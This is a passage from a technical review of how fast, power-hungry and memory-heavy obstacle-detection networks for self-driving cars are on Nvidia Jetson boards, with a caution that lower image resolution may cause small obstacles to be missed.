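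The closest recent measurement is for PixOOD, a detector that compares image features with typical features of known classes instead of reconstructing images. In *Towards Real-Time PixOOD*, De Martino, Aromolo and colleagues (2026) adapted it to the Jetson AGX Orin, a much more powerful board. They cut the time per frame from 240 to 13.3 ms by moving all the scoring to the graphics processor and compiling the networks with TensorRT, Nvidia's software for speeding up trained networks. Processing each frame used 0.44 joules. The paper doesn't report running a driving network at the same time. De Martino and colleagues knew of no earlier systematic study of such detectors' speed and energy use on embedded automotive hardware.

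That speed is for images 640 pixels wide, whereas the paper's accuracy results on Lost and Found are for images 2,048 pixels wide. At the smaller size, the average Lost and Found obstacle would cover about 160 pixels, less than one of the 14-by-14-pixel patches the network processes. The network may therefore miss obstacles at the smaller size that it detects at the larger one.

Driving models can take far longer than this on the same board. In *Trailblazer-F* (2026), two models took 1.7 and 5.1 seconds per plan on a Jetson AGX Orin, or 0.87 and 3.7 seconds after being sped up. If a detector had to wait for the fastest of these plans, even a 13 ms score could come 0.87 seconds late, after a car at 120 km/h had travelled another 29 metres.

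Memory seems less of a constraint. The driving model in *DRIFT* (2026) used up to 0.48 GiB of graphics memory on the same board, or 1.69 GiB with its language model loaded. Feng and colleagues' largest detector took up 101 MB. The comparison is rough because a detector also needs working memory while it runs.

Nvidia sells Jetson boards mainly for robots and other embedded devices, and has a separate Drive line for cars. We found no public timing from 2025 or 2026 for a reconstruction detector on an automotive-grade chip that was also running a driving network. Such a test would need to report the slowest scoring times as well as the median, since unusually slow scores preceded all five of the Duckiebot's collisions.
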